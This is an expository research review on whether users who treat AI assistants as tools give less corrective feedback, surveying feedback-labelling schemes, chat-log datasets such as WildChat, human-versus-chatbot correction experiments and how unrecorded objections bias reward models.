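# Whether treating AI as a tool reduces the corrective feedback users give

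## What counts as corrective feedback, and what does it mean to treat an AI as a tool?

Corrective feedback is anything a user says or does that indicates that an assistant's output was wrong, unwanted or incomplete. With AI assistants such as ChatGPT, it can help correct the current answer, and developers can use it to train the next model. One hypothesis is that users give less of it to an AI than they would give to a person because they see the AI as a passive tool.

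Suppose a manager types, "Tell my team the Friday meeting is moving up a day." She means Thursday, but the assistant drafts a note announcing a meeting on Saturday.

She could interrupt by pressing the stop button while the note is still appearing on her screen. She could type "No, Thursday", which is pushback: an explicit objection in words, whether a correction, a rejection or a report that something failed. She could retype the request more clearly without mentioning the mistake, or click the thumbs-down icon. She could make a silent exit, either opening a fresh chat or closing the window and writing the note herself, without saying what was wrong. Or she might not notice the error, and her team would get the note with the mistake in it. Silent exits and unnoticed errors are both invisible failures, meaning conversations in which the assistant failed and the user gave no overt sign of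 it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examines such cases in a sample of 100,000 chats.

Researchers disagree about which user reactions count as explicit feedback and which as implicit. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, call a typed "that's wrong" explicit, while Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, call the same sort of message implicit. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the clearest distinction in *UXBench*, a study of a large Chinese assistant. They define explicit feedback as a deliberate rating, such as a click on "dislike", and implicit feedback as a judgement inferred from what the user does next: repeating the question, complaining, or sending a new message too soon to have read the answer. By this definition, a correction such as "No, Thursday" is implicit,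 because someone has to infer from the text that the user is judging the answer. Ratings are reliable but rare. In 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues found 65 dislikes, compared with 10,337 repeated questions. The more plentiful implicit feedback is ambiguous, since a user who shares an answer may be pleased with it or complaining about it.

Linguists use the term repair for the ways speakers fix a misunderstanding. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) divides repair into three parts: a trouble source, an initiation that signals the problem, and a completion that solves it. In the manager's case, the trouble source is "up a day". She initiates repair with "No" and completes it with "Thursday". But a user can initiate repair without completing it. The paper tests language models with three increasingly specific initiations: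 a bare "Are you sure?", a question that names the doubtful answer, and a question that proposes a different one. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) grades corrections in a similar way, from "this is wrong" through "this is what's wrong" to "this is how to fix it". A user who says only "this is wrong" has objected, but has given the assistant very little information for fixing the answer.

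### Five labels for a follow-up message

To count objections in a log, Liu and colleagues, among others, sort the messages using a scheme that Don-Yehiya and colleagues proposed in 2024. The scheme counts any part of a user's message that refers to the model's last response as feedback, and it has four negative labels and one positive label.

| Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
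| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the request again, often more clearly | "Write to my team that Friday's meeting will be on Thursday." |
| Make aware with correction | Points out the error and how to fix it | "No, I meant Thursday." |
| Make aware without correction | Points out the error only | "That's the wrong day." |
| Ask for clarification | Asks about something the answer should have settled | "Saturday? Are you sure?" |
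| Positive feedback | Confirms or thanks | "Perfect, thank you." |

Liu and colleagues add a sixth label, "no feedback". When a message fits two of the negative labels, they use whichever comes first in this order: correction, bare complaint, request for clarification, rephrasing. They rarely needed this rule, because only 5 of the 443 messages they read fitted more than one label.

A bigger difficulty is deciding which feedback labels count as objections. In a small sample of chats, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 101 pieces of feedback. Of these, 92 carry a negative label and so count as corrective feedback in the broad sense. Only 31 point out an error outright, which is roughly what pushback means. People could therefore cite this sample to show either that users object often or that they seldom do.

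The labels can also be misleading. If a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and then says it should be vegan, the scheme labels that message "make aware with correction", even though the recipe was a fair answer to the original request. In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to screen out such cases. The model classified fewer than half of the negative messages as containing feedback that would apply to other users asking the same thing.

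An earlier scheme by Petrak and colleagues had an "ignore and continue" label for users who pass over an error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reasonably left it out, because someone must first check whether the answer was wrong before applying it, and their data had no such checks. Their five labels therefore cover only what users said and can't be used to count the objections users kept to themselves.

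### Two collections of chats

Much of the public evidence comes from two sets of conversations. One is *WildChat*, for which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered about a million chats between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving free access to ChatGPT's models to anyone who agreed to share the transcripts. They warn that most users probably worked in or around IT, that Reddit links may have brought in particular communities, and that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site requiring registration.

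*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million chats with 25 models, collected from April to August 2023 on a free website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side. Most visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models, so *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the chats as evaluation sessions.

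Someone testing a model may point out an error just to see what happens, or may record the failure and move on to the next test. An office worker who needs to send a message has different reasons for correcting the model or staying quiet. Both collections also contain conversations with models far weaker than today's.

### From a bad answer to a recorded objection

Four things have to happen before a bad answer leaves an objection in a log. The user has to notice the error. She has to care enough to act. She has to speak instead of leaving. And the system has to record what she said in a form that someone can later find. The complaint probability, the chance that a user who received a bad answer says so in a form the log records, is the product of the four:

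P(complaint) = P(notices) × P(cares, having noticed) × P(speaks, having cared) × P(system records it, once spoken)

The complaint rate alone doesn't show whether users are failing to notice errors, care about them or report them, or whether the system is failing to record their complaints. Suppose an assistant that summarises contracts makes subtle mistakes. If users notice 30% of them, always care and speak up 80% of the time, and the system records every complaint, the complaint probability is 24%. It is also 24% for an assistant that makes glaring mistakes if users notice every one, care about 80% of them and speak up in 30% of those cases. Making errors easier to see would help with the first assistant, while making objections easier or more worthwhile would help with the second. A reluctance to argue with a tool could explain much of the missing feedback only in the second case, and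 even there other explanations are possible. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes four barriers to feedback, including the difficulty of checking an answer and the effort of explaining what is wrong with it.

The recording step can miss much of the feedback users give. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search for the 101 pieces of feedback that a human reader had marked, it found 58. An analyst relying on the automatic search would not have known about the other 43.

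Many chats also end after a single answer, so they have no follow-up message to label. These make up about 59% of WildChat, based on figures from Zhao and colleagues, and roughly two-thirds of the LMSYS collection. Some of those users got what they wanted and others gave up, but their transcripts can look exactly alike.

### What the tool view is

People who treat an AI assistant as a tool see it as something to command or stop using, not as a partner that will adjust if they tell it that it is wrong. Part of this idea appears in an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The tool video presented a model as a means to goals that humans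 set. It drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "design stance", which means explaining a thing by its purpose.

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) distinguish a partner from an instrument by perceived agency. In their view, people can feel that they are teaming with an AI only if they see it as pursuing goals and making decisions, not merely producing outputs. Their questionnaire has a matching version for human partners, so researchers can measure both kinds of partnership on the same scale.

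Neither account implies that people won't correct a tool. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's case for designing AI as a "supertool" and dropping talk of teammates. His reason is that tools imply human control and clear responsibility. A user who feels in charge, and has no one's feelings to spare, might well object more. So the tool view would reduce corrective feedback only if users also believed that telling the assistant about its mistake is pointless. Someone can see AI as a tool without believing this, so whoever tests the hypothesis should measure that belief separately.

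Not everyone sees AI as a tool. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for a metaphor for AI in a survey that ran from May 2023 to August 2024. About 10% of the nearly 12,000 valid answers likened it to a tool and 8% to an assistant, and human-like metaphors became more common over the period. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), a study of AI help with problem solving, many participants described the AI as a reliable instrument, but the study treats this framing as dependent on context. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) reports that people working with software agents tend to see the agent as a partner when they think it knows more than they do, and as a tool when they think it knows less.

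This makes it hard to tell from a transcript whether a user sees the AI as a tool. Don-Yehiya and colleagues observe that a user who rephrases a request ignores the previous answer and writes as if the conversation were starting over. Rephrasing doesn't by itself show that the user holds the tool view, because people rephrase for colleagues who have misheard them as well as for search boxes.

### How reactions become training data

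User reactions can shape later models through a reward model, a second model trained to predict how well people will like an answer. Developers train it on logged conversations and users' reactions to them, such as a thumbs up or a complaint, so that it can score any answer in its context. The main model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Hong and colleagues trained a reward model on real users' reactions, and it predicted the reaction correctly 77% of the time on a test with equal numbers of good and bad cases. Reactions can also serve as a reward more directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. In either case, the training data contain the reactions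 that were recorded but not the opinions users never expressed. If the manager closes the window without reacting, the developers have to decide whether to discard her conversation or count her silence as approval, and the scores will depend on that choice.

### Three claims in one

The hypothesis that viewing AI as a tool reduces corrective feedback and thereby harms later models combines three claims. Each could be true while the others are false.

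One claim is that people object less to an AI than to a person. Chat logs alone can't establish this, because they contain no human helper for comparison. A fair test needs a human and a machine that make the same mistake in the same task, with the same means of objecting to each. The last condition is easy to get wrong. If a manager would interrupt a colleague in the doorway but not a chatbot, the reason may be that one objection is spoken and the other is typed.

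Another claim is that the tool view causes people to give less corrective feedback. A test of this would need to change how people see the assistant, keep the assistant the same, and count objections. Chen and colleagues used this kind of design, but they measured beliefs about the models and reliance on the models' answers instead of objections. A correlation would not be enough to show cause. People who know a subject well may lean towards the tool view, as the software study suggests, and also catch more errors. The tool view could then go along with more objections even if it made each person less inclined to object.

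The remaining claim is that losing this feedback harms training, which depends largely on the kind of objections that are lost. If users dropped complaints at random, and developers didn't mistake the silence for approval, developers would have fewer examples but could collect more. If complaints about subtle errors are lost more often than complaints about obvious ones, the reward model learns a biased estimate of what people dislike, and more data of the same kind won't correct it. Because people don't object to errors they haven't noticed, this could happen even if they objected to an AI as readily as to a colleague.

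## Do people correct an AI less than they would correct a person?

In the few experiments that varied whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person, people did less to clear up misunderstandings with the supposed machine and argued with it less. The effects were moderate to large, but the partner in each experiment was a fixed script, a disguised researcher or a chatbot that often gave nonsensical replies. Correction was also only part of what the researchers counted.

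### A chatbot with a human body

Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, came closest to a direct test. They had 108 adults in London each talk for ten minutes with Cleverbot, a chatbot whose replies often had nothing to do with what the person had just said. Participants spoke aloud on topics of their choice while a researcher in the next room typed their words into the program. Half read Cleverbot's replies on a screen. The other half sat opposite a graduate student who repeated the replies as they came through her earpiece, so that the chatbot seemed to have a human body. The researchers told 50 participants beforehand that a chatbot would supply the words, and let the other 58 assume they were talking to a person.

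The researchers then counted how often participants signalled a problem after each of Cleverbot's 3,612 turns, for instance by saying "What?" or "I don't understand", or by repeating a puzzling word as a question. These signals are called repair initiations. The coder did not know which group a transcript came from. *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (Corti, 2015), the doctoral thesis that contains the article, gives the full results. Knowing about the chatbot cut the odds of signalling a problem by 41% (95% confidence interval 14% to 59%). Reading the replies on a screen, instead of hearing them from a person, cut the odds by 32% (3% to 52%).

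A 41% cut in the odds means a somewhat smaller cut in frequency. For example, if uninformed participants queried 20% of Cleverbot's turns, informed ones would query about 13%.

LSE, where the researchers worked, published a summary of this experiment for the general public, *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot*. It states that the presence of a human body made no difference and that the researchers told half the participants they were talking to another person. The paper contradicts both claims and is the more reliable source.

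Whether a chatbot's words come from a human speaker or a screen matters here because ChatGPT users read them on a screen and know that a machine wrote them. In Corti's statistical model, the effect of knowing did not differ significantly between the two settings (p = 0.39), so the experiment can't settle whether it differs. If all the coefficients come from one model, the estimates taken at face value imply that knowing about the chatbot cut the odds by 41% among people facing a human speaker, but by only about 24% among people reading a screen. The second figure is more relevant to chat assistants. It may be lower because some of the people reading a screen who hadn't been told about the chatbot guessed from its repeated non sequiturs that a program was writing.

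Corti and Gillespie's measure also differs from what most people would call correcting an AI. Participants had no task, so Cleverbot had no answer to get wrong. In one conversation, a participant asked about a recent strike on the London Underground, got a reply about a celestial being, and said "Fair enough". A participant who tried harder might have asked what Cleverbot meant. That would count as corrective feedback in the broad sense, but it is very different from correcting a mistake, as in "No, I meant Thursday". The experiment shows that people are less likely to query a confusing reply when they know a machine wrote it. It seems reasonable to expect the same of a wrong reply, but the experiment did not test this.

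Participants were far more willing to explain themselves than the main result might suggest. When Cleverbot signalled that it hadn't understood something, they tried to clear it up about 84% of the time, and neither knowing about the chatbot nor reading from a screen made a significant difference. Corti suggests that people answer a request for clarification almost by reflex, whereas making one assumes that they can redirect their partner's attention. This fits the idea that people hold back because they doubt that a machine can adjust. But 210 occasions are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and Corti didn't measure what participants thought the chatbot could do.

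Their doubts would have been justified, since Cleverbot cleared up only 22% of the problems that participants pointed out. The table shows what people did after it failed to clear up a problem.

| Group | Queried again | Went along with the new reply | Changed the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speaker, not told of chatbot | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Human speaker, told | 26% | 56% | 18% |
| Screen, not told | 28% | 62% | 10% |
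| Screen, told | 23% | 54% | 24% |

Corti takes these figures as further support, since people persisted most in the first group and least in the last. I would not put much weight on a six-percentage-point gap when individuals varied so widely, and the last column follows no steady pattern.

More strikingly, most people in every group didn't point out the problem, including those who thought the woman in front of them was speaking her own words.

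### One script, two labels

Cleverbot's replies depended on what each participant said, so no two people in that experiment had the same conversation. Shechtman and Horowitz controlled the replies more tightly in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003). They asked 130 students to imagine being stranded in the desert by a plane crash and to rank twelve salvaged items, such as a flashlight and a litre of water, by their value for survival. Each student then discussed the rankings by text with a partner. The researchers told some students that the partner was a computer program and others that it was the student in the next room. In fact, every reply came from the same table of prepared comments, most of which argued that an item belonged higher or lower on the list.

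Students who thought they were writing to a person wrote 34.9 words per comment and spent 89 seconds on each, compared with 27.9 words and 72 seconds for those who thought they were writing to a program. Both differences are a little over half a standard deviation. The students who thought they were writing to a person also made more remarks that bore on the relationship, 11.9 per conversation compared with 2.8. The students rated the two supposed partners as equally expert, so a low opinion of the program's knowledge doesn't explain these differences.

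Many of those extra remarks were compliments, expressions of agreement or personal disclosures, which have little to do with correction. Two of the researchers' categories are more relevant. "Influencing" covers advice and commands such as "You should rank the water above the flashlight", and students made significantly more of these remarks to a supposed person. "Hostile" covers sarcasm and annoyance, but also plain negative feedback such as "You're wrong". Students made more of these remarks to a supposed person too, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.065). So students more often told a supposed person what to change, but there is weaker evidence that they more often said the person was wrong.

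One weakness is that the researchers dropped ten students who doubted that their human partner was real, but only two who doubted that their computer partner was. If the sceptics were also the more critical students, dropping them would have made students in the human condition look less critical than they were.

In *Chatbots as decision aids*, Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023) studied how people respond when an assistant contradicts them. In a messaging app, the assistant asked each of 48 French speakers 20 multiple-choice questions on wilderness survival. It was presented to half of the participants as "COCCO", a chatbot with a logo, and to the others as "Hugo", a researcher with a smiling photograph. In both cases, an experimenter sent the messages, following the same script. The assistant contradicted the participant's answer on up to half of the questions, whether or not the answer was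 right.

Participants changed their answer 64% of the time when COCCO contradicted them and 31% of the time when Hugo did. The gap was widest when the assistant gave no reason: participants then changed their answer half the time for COCCO and 13% of the time for Hugo. Keeping an answer is a way of rejecting what the assistant said, so by this measure participants pushed back against Hugo about twice as often. They also sent Hugo 75 messages justifying an answer, compared with four to COCCO.

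The participants' comments afterwards suggest that the chatbot's partners did not simply believe it. About a third of the participants, spread equally across the two groups, remarked that the assistant might not be leading them to the right answers. In the same comments, COCCO's partners raised eight problems or possible improvements, against two from Hugo's partners, and made more points overall (65 against 40). They had noticed faults but reported them to the researchers instead of the chatbot, so a log of their conversations would have missed much of what they thought.

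Amiot and colleagues offer a plausible reason. People paired with a chatbot may assume that it is being tested and save their comments for the people who built it, while those paired with a researcher may assume that they themselves are being studied and be more eager to defend an answer. Neither assumption would necessarily apply to an office worker who uses an assistant every day.

Some of the gap may come from differences other than the assistants' labels. COCCO replied in about two seconds, while Hugo took about twelve and had a typing indicator, more varied wording and occasional spelling mistakes. The percentages describe about 400 contradictions, but only 48 people produced them, so a few very stubborn or very compliant participants could have changed the figures substantially.

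Even if the label accounts for the whole gap, people may not have seen COCCO as a passive tool. Amiot and colleagues connect their result to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its performance warrants. People who defer to an AI because they think it knows better will correct it less without treating it as something to command.

### Ruder messages and useful corrections

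Some evidence seems to point the other way. In *Real conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hill, Ford and Farreras (2015) compared 100 instant-messaging conversations between people with 100 between people and the chatbot Cleverbot. People sent the chatbot shorter messages, used a narrower vocabulary and swore more. If people are less inhibited with a machine, they might also criticise it more freely.

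But a count of swear words doesn't measure how often people correct a chatbot. People can insult it without saying what it got wrong, as in "You useless heap of junk," or correct it politely, as in "Sorry, I think the meeting is actually on Thursday." The difference in swearing may also reflect why people were chatting, and not only whether they were talking to a person or a machine. People message their friends to keep in touch, while many went to Cleverbot to amuse themselves, sometimes by insulting it to see what it would say.

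People using an AI for a task seem to be brisk more often than abusive. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compares real users of an assistant with simulated ones. The simulated users were always polite, while the real users were mostly neutral and rarely impolite. The paper suggests that the real users may have seen the assistant as a tool and cared more about clarity and speed than about manners.

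The difference in tone between messages to people and messages to AI is fairly small. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness and formality than messages to AI assistants, 5.3% higher on grammar and 1.4% higher on variety of vocabulary. Messages to the AI were shorter and more direct, but they contained about as much substantive detail and emotion. *Mind the Gap* compared style and did not count objections, but it suggests that a blunt message to an AI is not necessarily less informative.

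Bluntness might make corrections to an AI easier to find. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) cites earlier work in which people reserved softened phrasing for human partners. A manager might say to a colleague, "I may have been unclear, but was that meant to be Thursday?" and to an AI assistant, "Wrong day." A program searching transcripts for objections would probably catch the second more reliably. A comparison using such a program could then undercount the corrections people give each other, and make the AI seem to receive more correction, relative to people, than it does.

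Hostility was also distinct from correction in Shechtman and Horowitz's experiment, where people were, if anything, more hostile to supposed humans. Nearly all of that hostility came from assertive students whose supposedly human partner was also assertive. They averaged almost three hostile remarks each, while most other groups averaged fewer than one. Assertive students stayed calm when the same pushy comments came from a supposed computer. Shechtman and Horowitz interpret the hostility as a power struggle, which has little to do with whether the other party has made a mistake. Some of the objections that people would make to a person but not to a machine may be of this kind, and developers would lose little by not hearing them.

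### How much people correct each other

A shortfall in feedback to AI only means something against what human helpers get, and that varies enormously with the kind of problem.

People often repair misunderstandings when they talk to each other. Dingemanse and colleagues found in 2015 that speakers start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, a figure cited by Abbaschian (2026) in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*. The pattern is similar across widely separated languages. Comparing this rate with the number of corrections in a chat log would be unfair, because spoken conversation is full of mishearings, which typed chat doesn't have, and can contain many small turns in the time it takes to read one long answer from an assistant. A fair comparison would count repairs per misunderstanding, which can't be calculated from the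 rate per minute.

The rate at which people offer each other criticism can be close to zero. In a field study for *Just Letting You Know* (2022), Abi-Esber and colleagues sent out people to conduct a survey with food or marker visible on their faces. Only 2.6% of the 155 people in the study mentioned it, even though the problem was obvious, easy to fix and quick to point out. In five further experiments, the researchers found that people hold back partly because they underestimate how much others want constructive feedback.

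The two baselines suggest that whether people correct an AI less than a person may depend on what has gone wrong. Asking "Did you say Thursday?" carries almost no social risk, and people do it constantly. Telling a colleague that a report is dull is awkward, and people often avoid it. Users can't embarrass an AI, so they might be readier to tell it that its report is dull. The experiments with supposed humans and machines leave this open because participants never had to judge work that their partner had made for them, which is the usual situation with an AI assistant. Cleverbot's partners were dealing with confusing replies, and the desert and wilderness tasks involved differences of opinion between near-strangers.

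If a draft note gives the wrong day, a manager might correct a human assistant more readily than ChatGPT, but she might be more willing to tell ChatGPT than the assistant that the note sounds stiff. If both were true, combining the two kinds of objection into a single rate would hide two opposite effects.

### Newer models

Cleverbot is a poor proxy for a current assistant. It resolved about one in five of the problems people raised, so they soon learned that asking rarely helped. A modern model usually tries again when corrected, which gives people who have seen this more reason to speak up. Corti suggested that the reluctance he measured might prove to be a "historical artifact" as machines improved and people grew up with them.

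People may also distinguish less sharply between humans and machines than they used to. Okada (2024), in *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, found that people without expertise in language models tended to treat one as if it were human. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) suggests that users may begin a chat as if typing into a search engine and move toward more human-like conversation as it goes on. But a fluent and knowledgeable model gives people more reason to defer to it, as COCCO's partners did, and its mistakes are harder to spot than Cleverbot's. It isn't obvious which of these changes matters more.

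Researchers could run a fair test with a modern model by showing all participants the same flawed replies and telling half that a person had written them. Recent studies come close to this design but do not quite match it. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), a study of how models explain things, reports that its researchers considered passing their model off as a person. They decided against it because earlier work had found that a convincing disguise would take considerable extra effort, such as slowing the replies to the speed of human typing.

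They considered it because of a trial run in which they told 28 people that they would be talking to a chatbot. One person put up with long answers as though they couldn't be changed, and never asked for shorter ones. Another learned little about the topic and blamed themselves, without considering that the chatbot might have explained it badly. The first case is almost exactly what the tool hypothesis predicts. But these were two people out of 28, and the trial had no human explainer for comparison, which matters because some people put up with long-winded colleagues too.

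Passing a model off as a person now looks less difficult. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), 142 people played a communication game with either another person or a language model. When the researchers instructed the model to write in a humanlike way, 59% of its partners took it for a person, a rate no different from guessing. With the model's ordinary style, only 12% did. Among people whose partner really was human, 84% believed so. The researchers measured these beliefs rather than assigning them, and the replies varied from game to game, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the belief. But it does show that a modern model can leave people unsure what they are talking to, so an experimenter could present the same replies as coming from either a person or an AI.

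Such an experiment would also need to let people interrupt, because people often correct each other that way in speech. Corti and Gillespie counted only what participants said after Cleverbot had finished a turn. In the two text-based experiments, each message arrived whole, so participants could not interrupt it. None of the three experiments shows whether someone who would interrupt a colleague to correct them would also interrupt an AI that is talking aloud, or would hear it out and say nothing.

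## How often do chat users say that an answer was wrong?

In the largest public study of failed chats, users visibly reacted to a problem in about one in five. The share was about half among failed chats in which the user sent more than one message. Other studies, most of them using the same collection of chats, report feedback rates from 4% to 92%, largely because they count different things.

### Failures in 100,000 chats

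Potts and Sudhof's *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* used language models to read 100,000 English-language chats from WildChat and assess whether the assistant had failed at any point and, if so, whether the user had reacted. The models found a failure in 62,557 chats, or 63%.

A failure was visible if the user responded to it, for instance by correcting the assistant, showing frustration or restating the request, and invisible otherwise. Mixed chats had both kinds. For example, a user might correct a wrong date without noticing that the assistant had also ignored half the request. Of the failed chats, 79% had only invisible failures, 12% had only visible ones and 9% were mixed.

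The labelling had two stages. In the first, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) each read the transcript and filled in a checklist of 63 signals. Some signals describe the assistant, such as "factual error" or "repetition", and others describe the user, such as "corrects AI" or "abandons thread". In the second stage, a model used only the completed checklists to classify the failure, if any.

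Splitting the work this way made the labels more consistent. The researchers measured agreement between labellers with kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. For the kind of failure, kappa was 0.84 when labellers worked from checklists and 0.62 when they worked from raw transcripts. For the more detailed failure types, it was 0.81 with checklists and 0.52 with raw transcripts.

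Part of that improvement comes from the second stage being easier, because the checklists already contain the hard judgements. The models agreed less on those judgements. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the AI, but only 0.49 for whether the answer contained a factual error and 0.20 for whether the assistant had made an assumption without saying so.

An earlier version of the paper shows how much the second question matters. It used one model and a checklist of 28 signals, and it counted a chat as a failure only if the user's goal went unmet. By that standard, 18% of chats failed, compared with 63% in the current version. The share of failures that were invisible was almost the same, at 78%. That stability is less reassuring than it looks, because both versions include a large group of chats in which any failure was bound to be invisible.

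The three most common types of invisible failure in the current version are:

- **The walkaway:** the user stops writing with the goal unmet and without saying that anything is wrong.
- **The silent mismatch:** the assistant gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant, and nobody points this out.
- **The confidence trap:** the assistant states something false with unwarranted certainty, and the user accepts it.

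A reluctance to correct a machine could explain some walkaways, but it can't explain confidence traps, because those users haven't noticed the error.

### Chats with only one message

In 63% of the sampled chats, the user sent only one message. Any failure in those chats was invisible by definition, because a visible failure requires a user reaction and the user wrote nothing after the answer. The share of failures that were invisible was 79% across the full sample, but 50% among chats with at least two user messages.

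All 13,189 visible and mixed failures must come from multi-turn chats, where they make up half of the failures. That implies about 26,400 failed multi-turn chats and 36,200 failed one-message chats. By this estimate, roughly three-quarters of the invisible failures come from one-message chats.

Excluding these chats would be wrong, because their users could have replied and didn't. But many of those users may have had nothing to complain about.

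Walkaways are especially hard to identify. Their cues in the labelling instructions include an unmet goal, an incomplete final answer and the lack of a further user message. Every one-message chat has the last cue, so its label depends on whether the model rates the answer as good enough. Labellers working from raw transcripts barely agreed about walkaways (kappa 0.16). Walkaways made up about 6% of failures in the earlier version of the paper, but they are the most common type in the current one. The same researchers studied the same collection both times, so the labelling probably explains more of the difference than users' behaviour does.

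The 50% figure for multi-turn chats has the opposite bias. People often send a second message because something is wrong with the first answer, and those who leave after a bad first answer are not counted. If the models' judgments of the multi-turn chats are roughly accurate, users probably react to between 21% (the figure for all failed chats) and 50% of failures.

Asking users is one way to check the models' judgements. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) gave college students a browser extension for submitting their ChatGPT conversations. The students also submitted a rating and a note on what they had wanted and how it had gone. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the note or rating showed that the student's goal had not been met. Of 194 conversations from 25 students, 23.1% failed. The failure rate was 12.0% for one-message chats and 30.0%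 for those with follow-up messages.

That 12.0% is far below the 41.7% of original answers that the models labelled as failures in a separate test on about 2,000 one-message WildChat chats. The comparison is loose, since the students used a newer version of ChatGPT, chose which conversations to submit and could report only the failures they had noticed. Still, it suggests that many people who leave after one answer do so because they have what they need.

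The students' notes also revealed failures that a reader of the transcripts would have missed. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but said in the note that the answers were inaccurate "about 10% of the time". Ojewale and colleagues found nothing in the transcript to suggest a failure. Another student stopped in the middle of a coding problem because going on felt like "too much work". Someone who reads only the transcripts can therefore mistake a satisfied user for a walkaway or a dissatisfied user for a content one.

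### Better models, but no users

WildChat's early transcripts come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* also tests newer models. The researchers took the one-message prompts from those 2,000 or so chats, had four newer models answer them, and labelled the new answers the same way. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, though the paper reports that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible.

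The second result follows from the design of the test, because no user saw the new answers and so nobody could have objected to them. It doesn't show whether people object more or less when they use a better model.

The drop in failures is more informative, although three of the four models tested also did the labelling and may have been lenient with answers like their own. Most failures went away on these prompts, which fits poorly with a prediction in the paper's earlier version. In that version, a Claude Opus model classified 91% of a sample of failures as involving the way the assistant and user interacted, and the researchers estimated that 94% of those would persist with a more capable model.

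If chatbots failed less often, users would object less often, even if they were just as willing to object. The share of failures that users object to could rise or fall.

### Why other counts run from 4% to 92%

Several studies count the messages in which users react to answers, without judging the answers themselves. Their results seem to contradict each other at first.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn WildChat chats for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision or a complaint about a factual error. It reports feedback in about 12.8% of the chats. Dissatisfaction appeared in 9.1% of chats and 4.4% of messages, and satisfaction appeared in 3.7% of chats. People sometimes cite the paper for a figure of under 4%, probably because they misread the satisfaction figure.

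Liu and colleagues found far more feedback. They hand-labelled each user message after the first in 109 conversations. In the WildChat conversations, they found feedback, almost all of it negative, in 30 of 34 second messages, 24 of 30 third messages, 26 of 29 fourth messages and 85 of 86 later ones.

*WildReward* (2026) found an intermediate rate. It used a model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and about 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no judgement.

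| Study | What counts as feedback | Unit | Which chats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Dissatisfaction | Messages | Multi-turn WildChat | 4.4% |
| Shi and colleagues | Satisfaction or dissatisfaction | Chats | Multi-turn WildChat | 12.8% |
| *WildReward* | Negative reaction | Follow-up messages | Sample of WildChat | 17% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Any of five labels, including rephrasing | Chats | First 1,000 multi-turn chats in WildChat | 48.5% |
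| Liu and colleagues | The same five labels | Follow-up messages | 74 LMSYS chats already known to contain feedback | 72% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same five labels | Follow-up messages | 34 mostly long WildChat chats | 92% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in how studies define feedback. Don-Yehiya et al. and Shi et al. both used language models to search multi-turn WildChat chats for feedback, and both counted chats, but Don-Yehiya et al. found it nearly four times as often. Their labels include rephrased requests and questions about missing information, which people can send without showing displeasure. The two groups also used different instructions and samples, so the definition may not account for the whole difference.

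The reported rate also depends on whether researchers count messages or chats. If each follow-up message has a 17% chance of being negative, independently of the others, a chat with two follow-ups has a 31% chance of containing at least one negative message, and a chat with five has a 61% chance. Two researchers studying the same five-follow-up chats could therefore report 17% and 61%. In the LMSYS collection, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that chats containing feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for all chats.

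The way Liu and colleagues chose conversations raised their figures more than anything else did. They took their LMSYS chats from an existing set of feedback examples, so every chat was included because a user had given feedback in it. They then sampled WildChat until they had about the same amount of feedback, roughly 200 pieces. Of the 34 WildChat chats, 29 had at least four user messages, while most chats in WildChat have one. Satisfied users tend to stop, so in a long chat the user is often still trying to get what they asked for. The 92% describes such users and shouldn't be applied to chat users in general.

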